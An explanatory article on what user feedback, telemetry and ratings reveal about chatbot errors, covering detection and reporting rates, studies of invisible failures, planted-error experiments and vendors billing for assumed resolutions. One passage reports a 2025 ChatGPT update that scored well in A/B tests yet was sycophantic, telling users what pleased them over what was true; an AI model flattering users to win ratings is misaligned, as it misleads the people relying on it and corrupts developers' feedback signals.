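# What user feedback and product data tell AI developers about errors nobody notices

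## What do AI developers record when people use their products?

AI companies learn how their systems perform in public use mainly from user feedback and product data. Explicit feedback is a judgement that a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down or a bug report. Telemetry is data that a product records automatically about its use, such as what people asked, how long they stayed and whether they came back. Analysts use telemetry to infer implicit feedback, which is a judgement that the user never stated but seemed to express by retrying, editing, accepting or leaving. Companies use all of this to find faults and to choose between versions of a model. They sometimes also use it as a reward signal, which is a score used in training to make some outputs more likely and others less likely.

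An error enters these records only if someone notices it and then reacts where the company can see. Often two companies are involved: a developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the model, and a deployer that builds the model into its own product or uses it in its own work, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its website. The developer does not automatically receive the reactions that reach the deployer.

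### One wrong answer, from start to finish

In an invented example, the owner of a small shop asks the chatbot built into her accounting program when her next tax return is due, and it gives a date two weeks too late. The company behind the program is the deployer, and the model comes from a developer she has never dealt with. The error can go through five steps, and it can stop at any of them: the model produces it, and then people notice, report, trace and correct it.

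Developers get the fullest record from production use, where a server log can hold the user's question, the answer, the time and the model version. But the log doesn't mark whether a date in the answer is wrong. Some customers also have zero data retention contracts, under which the developer does not store their inputs and outputs after answering.

No signal directly records whether the owner notices the mistake. She may see it at once because she remembers last year's date. If she then asks again or types "are you sure?", the conversation contains evidence of her doubt. Or she may find out two months later, when the tax office sends a penalty notice. The notice is a true outcome, meaning a later fact that shows whether the output was right, but it comes by post, so the product's telemetry doesn't record it.

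The user can report the error by clicking a thumbs-down, complaining in the chat or writing to customer support. Support tickets go to the accounting firm, so the developer hears of them only if the firm passes them on.

Tracing means linking the discovered error to the product, model version and request that produced it. A thumbs-down is attached to a particular answer, so most of these links are already made. But after a complaint about a fine, somebody at the accounting firm has to find the conversation, if it still exists, and work out which model was running that day.

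To correct the error, the deployer can give the chatbot a table of official deadlines, or the developer can change the model. Asking the updated chatbot the same question tests the fix directly. A drop in complaints is weaker evidence, because users may have given up complaining.

The error is undetected if the owner never notices that the date is wrong, and unreported if she notices but tells only her accountant. The developer has no record of the error in either case, but the remedies differ. A better feedback button may lead users to report more of the errors they notice, but it can't help with errors they don't notice. Both kinds can be invisible failures, meaning failures with no overt sign in the conversation.

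The share of errors that users report to the developer is *d* × *r*, where *d*, the detection rate, is the share of errors that users notice, and *r*, the reporting rate, is the share of noticed errors that they report. Suppose a model gives 1,000 wrong answers, *d* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.05. The developer then receives 20 reports, while 380 errors are noticed but not reported and 600 are never noticed. The developer would also receive 20 reports if *d* were 0.04 and *r* were 0.5, and could not tell from the reports alone which case applied.

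### What sets off each signal

Users can rate an answer by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under it. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, documented ChatGPT's feedback features in May 2023 and May 2024. In 2023, clicking either thumb opened a free-text box with a few checkboxes. By 2024, clicking thumbs-down opened a list of preset categories.

Regeneration is a request for a second answer to the same prompt. It is ambiguous implicit feedback, because people regenerate poems they liked as well as answers they distrust. After a regeneration, the 2023 ChatGPT interface displayed an explicit question about whether the new response was better, worse or the same.

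A developer can also show users two answers to the same prompt side by side and ask them to pick one, as OpenAI did with some ChatGPT users by May 2024. The developer then records which answer each user preferred. If both answers give the shop owner the same wrong date, the developer learns which one she thought read better, but not that the date is wrong.

Users copy and edit a model's text anyway, and a product can record both. It can log a press of the copy button, or compare the model's draft with the text the user finally sent. An edit can be very informative, but only when the user knows what needs fixing. When a user copies a date into her calendar, the product logs the same event whether the date is right or wrong. Coding assistants record a similar signal when they log whether a programmer accepts suggested code.

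Retention measures whether people come back and how much they use the product when they do. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, tracked daily messages per weekly active user, grouped by sign-up date. Usage grew within every group. The study attributes this to better models and to users gradually discovering new uses for them. Both explanations are plausible, and both are compatible with many undetected errors, since a user who trusts a wrong answer has no reason to leave.

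A support ticket requires the most effort from the user. She has to believe that something went wrong, decide that reporting it is worth her time, and find where to send the report. Unlike a click, a ticket can include details such as the penalty notice and an explanation of what led to it.

An A/B test uses the other signals to compare two versions of a product. The company shows each version to a random group of users and compares the groups' ratings, retention or other figures. Because chance decides who gets which version, a reliable difference between the groups comes from the versions and not from the kind of people in them. The test cannot find an error that doesn't show up in ratings or retention. A version that states the wrong date more confidently may well win. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when a ChatGPT update that had done well in such tests turned out to be sycophantic,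 tending to tell users what pleased them rather than what was true.

### How often users give feedback

Most public evidence on this comes from WildChat, a collection of 1.02 million conversations that people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party chatbot and agreed to share. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38,992 of these conversations contain feedback, a count it credits to an earlier project. It gives the share as 3.89%, but dividing the two figures gives 3.8%.

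That project is *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), and its table gives different numbers. Of 148,715 conversations with more than one turn, 5,447 contain a sign of satisfaction and 13,582 a sign of dissatisfaction, about 12.8% together. This share is higher than 3.89% partly because it excludes conversations that end after one question and one answer. Those contain no written reaction to the answer, and they evidently make up most of the million. The counts of conversations with feedback also differ, so 3.89% is best taken as a rough order of magnitude.

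Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 read each user message against 18 criteria, nine for satisfaction and nine for dissatisfaction. Thanks, praise, a friendly joke and the sharing of personal details count as satisfaction. Requests for revision, complaints about style and calls for more detail count as dissatisfaction. Only one of the 18 criteria concerns factual mistakes. The researchers compared GPT-4's labels with human ones using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They got 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, which they describe as similar to human performance.

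Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, studied individual messages instead of whole conversations. They sampled 10,000 cases from WildChat in which a user wrote again after an answer, and had an AI model classify the follow-up messages. About 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. They then inspected 200 of these by hand and found that about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. The negative messages aren't an exact count of errors, because some came from users annoyed that the model had properly refused a sensitive request.

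A broader definition gives a much higher figure. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) read 300 multi-turn conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, and dropped those that were offensive or not in English. Of the 223 left, 77 contained feedback, which is about 35%, though the paper gives the share as about 30%. But of the 101 pieces of feedback, 37 were users repeating or rephrasing a request and 24 were users asking for clarification. Users told the model it was wrong in only 31, and also supplied a correction in 18 of those.

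When they adapted the earlier scheme, Don-Yehiya and colleagues also dropped its category for users who ignore an error and carry on. They did so because these users give no feedback, and because one can recognise the case only if somebody has already marked the error. In an older set of 100 chatbot conversations where annotators had marked the errors, there were 48 errors and 11 pieces of feedback.

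Coding rules can even differ on whether a user's question counts as positive or negative feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues classify a request for clarification as negative because the answer lacked something. Peng and colleagues, in building their training data, treated a relevant follow-up question as mildly positive because the user was engaged. Both readings have some merit, and implicit feedback generally has this ambiguity. Our shop owner's "and is that the same for sole traders?" could mean that she is satisfied or that she has begun to doubt the answer.

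### How OpenAI labels an exchange Good or Bad

OpenAI has far more conversations than any public collection, and Chatterji and colleagues published a measure of quality based on about 1.1 million of them. They gave GPT-5 a user's message, some of the surrounding conversation and the user's next message. GPT-5 looked for satisfaction or dissatisfaction in that next message and labelled the exchange Good, Bad or Unknown. OpenAI has not disclosed the prompt given to GPT-5. The label depends on the user's reaction, whereas an AI grader is a model that judges whether another model's output is correct. If the shop owner replies "great, thanks" to the wrong date, the exchange would probably be labelled Good.

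In late 2024, Good exchanges were about three times as common as Bad ones, and by July 2025 they were more than four times as common. The ratio ranged from 1.7 for images and other media to more than seven for chat and self-expression, with technical help at 2.7, so some of the rise could come from changes in what people ask for. Technical help fell from 12% to around 5% of messages over roughly the same year, which would raise the ratio, but media requests grew from 2% to just over 7%, which would lower it.

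To validate the measure, three human annotators labelled user satisfaction in 149 exchanges from WildChat. Their agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa (the version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.13 and a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.22. Annotators' agreement on whether a message was related to work was 0.66. GPT-5's agreement with the annotators' majority label on satisfaction was 0.14. The annotators didn't see the chatbot's answers, partly because these are long and can take an expert to evaluate. They saw the user's message, a one-sentence summary of what came before and the user's next message. Chatterji and colleagues kept the measure and argued that the low figures mainly reflect how hard it is to infer satisfaction from text. That seems right, and it is also a reason not to rely on the ratio.

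They then compared the labels with thumbs ratings, using about 60,000 answers that had both a rating and a follow-up message. Thumbs-up made up 86% of the ratings. After a thumbs-up, the next message was 9.5 times as likely to get the label Good as Bad. After a thumbs-down, Good and Bad were about equally likely, so the label is less reliable for answers users disliked, which are the ones a developer looking for errors most needs it to identify.

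By a rough estimate, users gave well under one thumbs rating per hundred messages. The 60,000 rated answers came from a 1-in-10,000 sample of a year's conversations, which scales up to about 600 million. Daily messages grew from 451 million to 2.6 billion over that year, so users sent at least 160 billion. The estimate leaves out ratings with no message after them, and it would also be too low if the sample came from a table that was already a sample, as the study's main one did.

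Thumbs ratings are 86% positive, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues found about 15 negative remarks for every positive one. Their explanation is that correcting the model may get the user a better answer, while thanking it gets nothing. A thumbs-down gets the user nothing either, so users lack that reason to give one, though this may not fully explain the difference. A developer could conclude that users are mostly pleased or mostly displeased depending on which signal it uses. OpenAI's newer public dataset, *Signals individual data*, has messages up to September 2026 and covers topics, work use, regions and age groups, but it can't resolve this because it doesn't cover the quality of answers.

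### What a feedback button lets a user say

Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI has used answers people flagged as non-factual to train the reward models behind GPT-4, so the design of the feedback button affects training. They identify several limits in the interface. Only a user can give feedback, and only on an answer to a prompt. Someone who receives a wrong letter that a colleague wrote with ChatGPT cannot report the error there. Users rate answers individually and cannot compare notes and submit a shared finding. The 2023 checkboxes steered complaints into the terms of a scheme common among developers, in which a good answer is helpful, honest and harmless.

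Users could not change feedback once they had submitted it, which is the most serious limit for errors that come to light late. If the shop owner gave the wrong date a thumbs-up in March, they could not change it when the penalty notice arrived in May.

Cooper and Zafiroglu also surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. They recruited partly among people who had already given feedback, so the results show which forms of feedback people choose but not how common feedback is. About 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 63% had rated a regenerated answer, and 29% had written in the text box, the only one of the three where users can explain what was wrong. Among 78 respondents who had used none of the three, the most common reason was not knowing the option existed.

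Sharma and colleagues heard the same in interviews with 16 chatbot users. Several of the less experienced ones had not realised they could give feedback. When the experienced ones saw faults, they repeated the prompt, started a new chat, tried a competitor's model or fixed the text themselves instead of giving feedback. Some users found it hard to explain why an answer was wrong. Errors can go unreported in all these cases, although a repeated prompt leaves a trace that an analyst might notice.

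Other remarks suggest that some errors go unnoticed. One participant did not check every line and called the review "more of a gut check". Another copied and pasted the output without further thought when short of time.

A better interface can raise the reporting rate. In a second study, Sharma and colleagues gave 20 people a redesigned chat window in which they could comment on highlighted passages and have the model ask what they meant. These users gave better feedback, and gave it more often, than they did in ChatGPT. The tasks were to write from their own experience, so they knew better than the model what was wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot for a tax deadline usually knows less about the answer than the model does.

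## How often does an AI error leave no sign in the conversation?

People who know less than the model about a subject have little reason to object to its mistakes, so counting their objections won't show how many it made. Researchers have tried two other methods. Some judge the answers in real conversations themselves and then check whether the user reacted. Others plant errors in a chatbot's answers and measure how many people catch them.

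In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, and found failures in 62,557 of them. The failure was visible in 12% of these, meaning the user openly reacted to it, for instance by correcting the chatbot or complaining. It was invisible in 79%, and the other 9% had failures of both kinds. A developer who watched only for open reactions would have missed about 49,000 failed conversations.

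AI models labelled the conversations in two stages, which Potts and Sudhof (2026) also describe in *A paradox of AI fluency*, a follow-up on user skill. First, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each read every conversation and noted signs of good or bad quality, using a scheme the models had developed over several rounds with guidance from the two researchers. Opus 4.6 then used the three sets of notes to decide whether the conversation contained a failure, whether the failure was visible and what type it was.

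### What the failures look like

*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) includes a typical visible error. A student asked ChatGPT for the mean of some scores, got 11, and then asked whether it wasn't 12.167. ChatGPT apologised and agreed. The student already had the right value, so the error took one extra message to correct and left a clear trace in the conversation.

Potts and Sudhof sort invisible failures into eight types. In a confidence trap, the model states something wrong with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it. One WildChat user asked which US city had the most gun murders in 2019, and the chatbot named Baltimore. The user asked for the number and got 348 homicides, then asked about Chicago and got 492. The chatbot didn't acknowledge that this contradicted its first answer, and the user didn't object, so the conversation counts as a confidence trap. But a user who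 asks about Chicago after being told Baltimore may well suspect that the first answer was wrong.

In a silent mismatch, the model answers a different question from the one the user meant, and the answer is plausible enough that nobody objects. Suppose the shop owner with the accounting program asks when her return is due, meaning her sales tax return. The chatbot gives the correct date for income tax, and she misses her sales tax deadline.

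A walkaway is a conversation that the user leaves without getting what they needed and without complaining. The shop owner might ask which of her expenses she can deduct, get a general lecture on bookkeeping, and close the window. Potts and Sudhof call this the hardest type to identify, because the only evidence is that the user stopped writing.

Visible failures are unusually common in software development. Potts and Sudhof point out that code is easy to check, and that the people asking are often experts who tell the chatbot when it is wrong. Code that crashes also produces an error message that the user can paste into the chat, although some defects surface only long afterwards. Potts and Sudhof suggest that in fields with few visible failures, users may not be noticing the mistakes.

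### How much the 79% depends on the method

"Failure" here covers much more than factual error. In one case, a teacher asked for 75 words of directions for leading the first meeting of a group of teachers at the school. The chatbot wrote a longer, generic text without asking which grade or subject the group taught. In another, a user asked whether a new employee in Stockholm was entitled to parental leave. The chatbot said the employee generally was. Claude Opus, which reviewed the conversation, judged this wrong because it left out a minimum period of employment. Only the second failure is likely to be an undetected error, since the teacher could see that the text was too long, but the employer probably had no idea that anything was missing.

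An earlier version of the paper counted only conversations where the model failed to do what the user had asked. It found 29,640 failures in 168,563 conversations, or 18%, compared with 63% in the current version, so the failure rate depends heavily on how failures are defined and labelled. The invisible share is much steadier. It was 78% in the earlier version, almost the same as now.

Unusual users also affect the number. In their follow-up, Potts and Sudhof found that 16% of their sample came from people trying variants of one viral prompt for writing instructions to Midjourney, an image generator. The prompt seems to have worked badly with the models of the time. After removing these conversations and another large cluster, they found failures in 6,917 of 20,969 conversations (33%). The 100,000 conversations in the main study probably include many of the same Midjourney prompts.

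The share of failures that are invisible has stayed steady partly because 63.5% of the conversations in the earlier version's sample had only one question and one answer. The user writes nothing after the answer in these conversations, so a failure in one of them is almost certain to be invisible.

Potts and Sudhof replied to this objection that single-turn conversations don't account for most invisible failures, because 54.7% of failures in longer conversations were invisible too. Their own counts imply otherwise. If all 6,582 visible failures occurred in longer conversations, those conversations had about 14,500 failures, of which about 7,900 were invisible. The remaining 15,100 or so of the 23,058 invisible failures, roughly two-thirds, would then have occurred in conversations that ended after one answer.

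In the current version, half of the failures in longer conversations are invisible. This is a better guide than 79% to how often people don't mention a failure when they have the chance. It may still be somewhat too high, because the failure sometimes comes in the last answer.

### Can AI models judge the answers?

For the earlier version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its main annotator, Potts and Sudhof each read 100 conversations alongside the model's analysis. They judged the labels to be high quality and found that the model often caught problems they tended to overlook. But people who read someone else's analysis first tend to agree with it, so this is weaker evidence than independent labelling would have been. Claude Opus later reviewed 1,038 of the failures and confirmed 93%, but Opus comes from the same developer as Sonnet and may make some of the same mistakes.

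They also used other models to repeat the labelling on 2,000 conversations. Opus 4.6 produced much the same mix of types. GPT-5.2 put many more failures into the catch-all type, for conversations that failed with no further sign of why. Potts and Sudhof concluded that GPT-5.2 was worse at the task. They may be right, but only human labels for those conversations could show whether they are. Two models can also produce the same mix of types while disagreeing about many individual conversations.

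Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that the annotators had another advantage, because they were much more capable than the models that wrote the answers. A developer checking its newest model doesn't have this advantage. OpenAI is optimistic about this kind of checking, and reports on its alignment blog that reasoning models can identify misbehaviour in conversations even when the users are unaware of it, and that more capable models do this better.

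*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested how well a model could repair answers containing planted errors, such as a swapped name or a missing key fact. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 81.7% of cases on its own, and in 90.9% when it also had a short remark from a simulated user about the problem. A model that leaves nearly a fifth of planted errors unrepaired would probably also miss some as an annotator, although repairing an error is not the same as detecting it.

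### Newer models fail less often

Potts and Sudhof also reran 2,000 of the prompts with newer models. The share of failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The people who wrote the prompts never saw the new answers, so "invisible" here must be a judgement about the kind of failure rather than a record of users' reactions. Part of the drop may come from the labelling, since a model is less able to detect faults in answers as good as its own.

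The drop is still much larger than you would expect from the earlier version of the paper, in which Claude Opus judged that 94% of the failures it reviewed would definitely or probably persist with a more capable model. It reasoned that most involved habits of interaction, above all answering an unclear request without asking what the user meant. The samples differ, so the rerun doesn't test this forecast directly. But if newer models eliminated more than three-quarters of the failures, the forecast was probably much too pessimistic.

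A lower failure rate doesn't necessarily make the remaining failures easier to find. Assume that a model fails in 8% of a million conversations and that 75% of those failures are invisible. The developer would still have 60,000 failed conversations in which the user didn't openly react, scattered among 920,000 successful ones.

### What the 79% says about the detection rate

Users reacted openly in 21% of the failed conversations, counting the mixed ones, so they noticed at least one problem in roughly that share. The remaining 79% includes people who noticed nothing, people who noticed and fixed the text themselves, and people who noticed and left. Across all the failed conversations, *d*, the share of errors that users notice, could therefore be anywhere from about 0.2 to nearly 1, and we can't narrow that range from silence alone.

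The 79% figure shows that a developer who relies on users' open reactions in the chat will miss most of the failures that an AI annotator can find, but it doesn't show that users overlook 79% of AI errors.

### Do skilled users leave more signs?

In their follow-up, Potts and Sudhof sampled about 1,000 English conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how skilfully each user worked with the chatbot on a four-level scale from minimal to high. The results below exclude the Midjourney cluster and the other large one.

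The most skilled users had at least one failure in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least skilled, partly because skilled users attempted harder tasks. But only 22.1% of the most skilled users' failures were invisible, compared with 85.6% for the least skilled, because skilled users tended to question answers and ask for changes.

The gap in what users experience is smaller than the gap between those two percentages. Multiplying each percentage by the group's failure rate gives about 14 conversations with an invisible failure per 100 for the most skilled users and about 21 for the least skilled. Skilled users still have many invisible failures, and these occur on harder tasks.

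Potts and Sudhof also fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of skill from the effects of conversation length, task difficulty and subject area. Each step up the four-level skill scale doubled the odds that a failure was visible, and each additional turn raised the odds by about 14%. Each step up a five-point difficulty scale lowered the odds by about 37%. This last result is the most worrying for developers because it suggests that failures on harder tasks are less likely to be visible.

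The result on skill is partly circular, because the annotator counts passive acceptance of an answer against a user. Passive acceptance was the strongest single indicator of the two lowest skill levels, so users who let failures pass get low ratings partly for that reason. The rating also measures skill with AI, not knowledge of the subject. A tax accountant who types curt questions might get a low rating and still spot a wrong deadline immediately.

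### Experiments with planted errors

An experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers know where the error is. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants. Participants solved puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tend to have an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten.

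Some participants could consult a chatbot if they wanted. Hidden instructions made it give correct answers to some puzzles and wrong answers to others. In the first experiment, when the chatbot was right, participants who had it did 25 percentage points better than those without it, and when it was wrong, they did 15 points worse. Using it also made people more confident, even after it had given them a wrong answer.

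Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that this experiment had 359 participants, and that those who consulted the chatbot followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, reports that across all three experiments, participants accepted faulty answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time.

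These puzzles are hard even without a chatbot, so the 19.7% shouldn't be read as a detection rate of about 0.2. With faulty advice, participants got about 31% right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Adding back the 15 points gives about 46% for people working alone, so many of those who accepted a wrong answer would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway. Many people who consult a chatbot in ordinary life would also get the answer wrong on their own, since they often ask because they don't know it.

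Shaw and Nave then tested whether the result held under different conditions. In the second experiment, half of the participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, the researchers offered payment for correct answers and told participants after each puzzle whether they were right. Faulty advice still lowered accuracy in both. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the faulty advice, while those who enjoyed thinking hard and those who scored higher on fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) were less likely to.

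In everyday tasks, people can check an answer against a source. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants had the task material on one half of the screen and a chatbot and search engine on the other. The researchers planted plausible misinformation in the chatbot's answers and measured how much of it reached the participants' final work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which summarises the experiment, reports that 77 participants took part and that the tasks were a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. The participants who relied most on the chatbot often copied whole paragraphs and did not read the task carefully at the start. Some hesitated over the misinformation but still used it.

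That hesitation is hard to capture in a single detection rate, because users can suspect an answer is wrong without being sure. *Is That Clear?* (2026) measured suspicion separately. The researchers planted violations in a chatbot's answers and let participants request changes. They compared a chatbot that asked clarifying questions with one that didn't.

Without clarifying questions, participants named the planted violation in 38% of the faulty answers. They said they had noticed it in 50%, or 73% counting answers where they only suspected that something was wrong. In the terms used earlier, *d* was about 0.5, and *r*, the share of noticed errors that people report, was about 0.76. With clarifying questions, participants named the violation in 30% of faulty answers and said they had noticed it in 40%, so *d* was about 0.4 and *r* was about 0.75. Both values of *d* rely on self-reports, and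 some participants may have claimed to notice more than they did.

In this experiment, most of the unreported errors were ones people didn't notice or only suspected, and a smaller share were ones they noticed but didn't name. The reporting rate is probably much lower in ordinary use, because nobody has asked the user to review the answer and request changes.

The differences between the two chatbots were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that clarifying questions make people less alert overall. But it suggests that they can make people less alert to violations close to what a question covered. When the chatbot asked questions, participants named the violation in 37% of the answers where it was unrelated to a question, but in only 23% of those where it was close to one. They also accepted paragraphs more often when the violation was close to a question. They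 may have assumed that the chatbot would get a point right after asking about it.

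## What does silence from users say about whether an answer was right?

When users don't complain about a chatbot's answer, a developer can usually infer very little about whether it was right, as a short calculation shows. How much the developer can infer depends on how often users notice errors and report them. Most answers draw no complaint, and some companies that sell AI agents for customer service come close to counting such answers as correct when they calculate their bills.

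### Calculating the complaint rate

Let *e* be the error rate, the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Users report *d* × *r* of these errors (the detection rate times the reporting rate), so the share of all answers that are wrong and draw a complaint is *e* × *d* × *r*. Users also complain about some correct answers, because they are mistaken themselves, dislike the tone or click the wrong button. If *f* is the share of correct answers that draw a complaint, these add (1 − *e*) × *f*. The complaint rate *c* is the sum of the two:

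*c* = *e* × *d* × *r* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Answers without a complaint make up 1 − *c* of the total. They include the wrong answers that nobody reported, which are *e* × (1 − *d* × *r*) of the total. Dividing one by the other gives the chance that an answer is wrong when nobody has complained about it:

*e* × (1 − *d* × *r*) / (1 − *c*)

For a hypothetical Model A, *e* is 10%, *d* is 20%, *r* is 10% and *f* is 0.2%. Out of a million answers, 100,000 are wrong. Users notice 20,000 of these and report 2,000. They also complain about 1,800 of the 900,000 correct answers, so the developer receives 3,800 complaints, a rate of 0.38%.

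The other 996,200 answers draw no complaint, and 98,000 of them, or about 9.8%, are wrong. The developer would have put the chance of error at 10% before seeing any feedback, so silence barely changes the estimate. A complaint is much more informative. Of the 3,800 complaints, 2,000 concern real errors, so a complaint raises the estimate from 10% to about 53%.

Silence is evidence that an answer was right only if users complain about a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones, meaning that *d* × *r* is larger than *f*. If users noticed 1% of errors and reported a tenth of those, they would complain about 0.1% of wrong answers. If they also complained about 0.2% of correct ones, a complaint would be a slight sign that the answer was right. This could happen with tax advice, where the correct answer is often unwelcome and a wrong one is hard to spot.

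### A worse model can draw fewer complaints

Assume that Model B is wrong 15% of the time, users notice only 10% of its errors, and *r* and *f* are the same as before. Out of a million answers, 150,000 are wrong. Users notice 15,000 of them and report 1,500. They also complain about 1,700 correct answers, so the developer receives 3,200 complaints, a rate of 0.32%.

Model B makes 50% more errors than Model A but draws about 16% fewer complaints. A developer choosing between them by complaints would pick Model B, even though nearly 15% of its answers that draw no complaint are wrong.

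Having more users doesn't solve this. With a million answers, the developer can measure Model A's complaint rate, *c*, to within about 0.012 percentage points, and with a hundred million, to within about 0.0012. But it still can't tell which combination of *e*, *d* and *r* produced that rate. All the combinations below give a complaint rate of 0.38% if *f* is 0.2%.

| Error rate (*e*) | Share of errors that users report (*d* × *r*) | Chance of error if nobody complains |
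|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.2% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| 20% | 1.1% | 19.9% |
| 40% | 0.65% | 39.9% |

The complaint rate sets a lower limit on the error rate, but no useful upper limit. If users reported every error, a complaint rate of 0.38% would mean that about 0.18% of answers were wrong, so the true error rate can't be below that. The developer doesn't know *f* either, unless it checks which complaints are justified.

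An A/B test has the same problem. It makes the two groups of users alike, but *d* depends on the errors as well as the users. If one model makes blatant mistakes and the other makes subtle ones, equally attentive users will notice a larger share of the blatant ones. A fall in complaints is good evidence of fewer errors only if the errors are about as easy to notice as before.

Fixing the errors that users notice can reduce complaints by a larger share than it reduces errors. Suppose Model A's developer removes all 20,000 errors that users would have noticed. Complaints fall by about half, from 3,800 to 1,840, but errors fall by only a fifth, from 100,000 to 80,000. The remaining complaints are all about correct answers, so the developer can learn nothing from them about the remaining errors.

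### Missing data and unverified patients

Statisticians would describe this as a missing data problem. The developer wants a label of right or wrong for each answer but has one for only a few. This would do little harm if the labels were missing by chance, because the labeled answers would then be representative of the rest. It would also be manageable if whether a label was missing depended only on information in the log. For example, if students gave feedback more often than lawyers and the product recorded each user's occupation, an analyst could give the lawyers' feedback more weight.

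Data are missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything on record. User feedback is missing in this way because whether a wrong answer gets a label depends on whether the user noticed the error, and subtle errors are the most likely to go unlabeled. Weighting the recorded feedback can't correct for this by itself, because the log doesn't identify the unnoticed errors. An analyst has to assume a value for *d* or measure it in some other way.

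Medical researchers have a similar problem called verification bias. They check the accuracy of a new screening test against a more reliable test, such as a biopsy. But a biopsy is unpleasant and sometimes risky, so doctors mostly perform it on patients whose screening test was positive.

In a hypothetical study, 1,000 people are screened for a disease that 100 of them have. The test is positive for 60 of the people with the disease and 45 of those without it. Doctors biopsy all 105 people who tested positive but only one in ten of the 895 who tested negative, so they find about four of the 40 cases the test missed. The test appears to detect 94% of cases, because 60 of the 64 known cases tested positive, but it actually detects 60%.

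A complaint is like a positive screening test, and the developer's investigation is like the biopsy that follows. A developer that investigates only complaints can learn how many of them are justified, but not how many errors went unreported. Doctors can estimate how many cases a screening test misses by also doing biopsies on a random sample of the patients who tested negative. If they biopsy one in ten of those patients and find four cases, they can estimate that the test missed about forty. A developer can estimate its unreported errors in the same way, by auditing a random sample of the answers that drew no complaint.

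### When silence is informative

Silence would halve the chance of error in the Model A example only if users reported about 53% of all errors instead of 2%. A rate that high is plausible only when errors are obvious, harmful to the user and easy to report.

Suppose a travel company's AI agent books airport taxis and gets 10% of the bookings wrong. A passenger whose taxi doesn't come will almost certainly notice and has a strong reason to press the help button in the app. Assume that passengers notice 95% of the wrong bookings and report 90% of those, with *f* still at 0.2%. A booking that nobody complained about then has about a 1.6% chance of being wrong. If the app has no help button and *r* falls to 10%, that chance rises to 9.2%, even though passengers notice just as many errors.

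For silence to be informative, an error would also have to harm the person who notices it. A customer will probably report a refund that is £50 too small but may well keep quiet about one that is £50 too large. Users also need time to discover an error, so a customer's silence before Friday doesn't show whether a taxi booked for Friday will come. In the case of the shop owner whose accounting chatbot gave her the wrong tax deadline, silence would become informative only after the penalty notice arrived, and only if she could be expected to connect the penalty with the chatbot and tell the company.

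### How sellers of AI agents bill for silence

Silence is better evidence that an answer was right in customer service than in most chatbot conversations, because customers usually have a problem that matters to them and can ask again in the same window. Several companies base their prices on this silence.

The best-known example is Fin, an AI agent that businesses use to answer their customers' questions, made by the company formerly called Intercom. Businesses pay $0.99 for each conversation Fin resolves, beyond the 50 included in its $49 monthly plan. They pay the same price whether the resolution is confirmed or assumed. A resolution is confirmed if the customer replies with something like "that helped". It is assumed if the customer leaves without asking for more help, and 24 hours of silence after Fin's last answer is enough.

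Under Fin's terms, the business still pays if a customer is frustrated with an answer and leaves, unless Fin detected the frustration and passed the conversation to a person. Velasco (2026), in *Pricing por resultado en IA*, a post on a Spanish business blog, calls the seller a referee on the payroll because it decides whether there was a result and gets paid when it decides there was.

Salesforce has a similar rule for its own Help Agent, which costs $2 per resolution. According to Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, when a customer stops replying, Salesforce treats the matter as resolved after two hours in a text chat or ten minutes on a voice call. It does so if the two sides have exchanged at least two turns of messages and the customer has neither given negative feedback nor asked for a person. Prasad Raje, the executive responsible for the product, told Martin that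 when a customer closes the tab, "we have no visibility into why or what they do next."

This is hard to reconcile with Salesforce's announcement. The trade site Salesforce Ben quotes it as promising no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy", but under the rule Raje described, the business pays when an unhappy customer leaves after two turns without saying anything more.

Zendesk waits 72 hours, then uses an AI model to judge whether the conversation satisfactorily resolved the request. If the model classifies it as resolved, Zendesk calls the case a "verified resolution" and deducts its cost from the business's allowance. Otherwise, Zendesk calls it a "contained resolution" and deducts nothing. Zendesk introduced these tiers in May 2026. Smaller companies have copied the simpler rule of treating silence as a resolution. SparrowDesk, for example, also bills for an "assumed resolution"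 after 24 hours without a reply.

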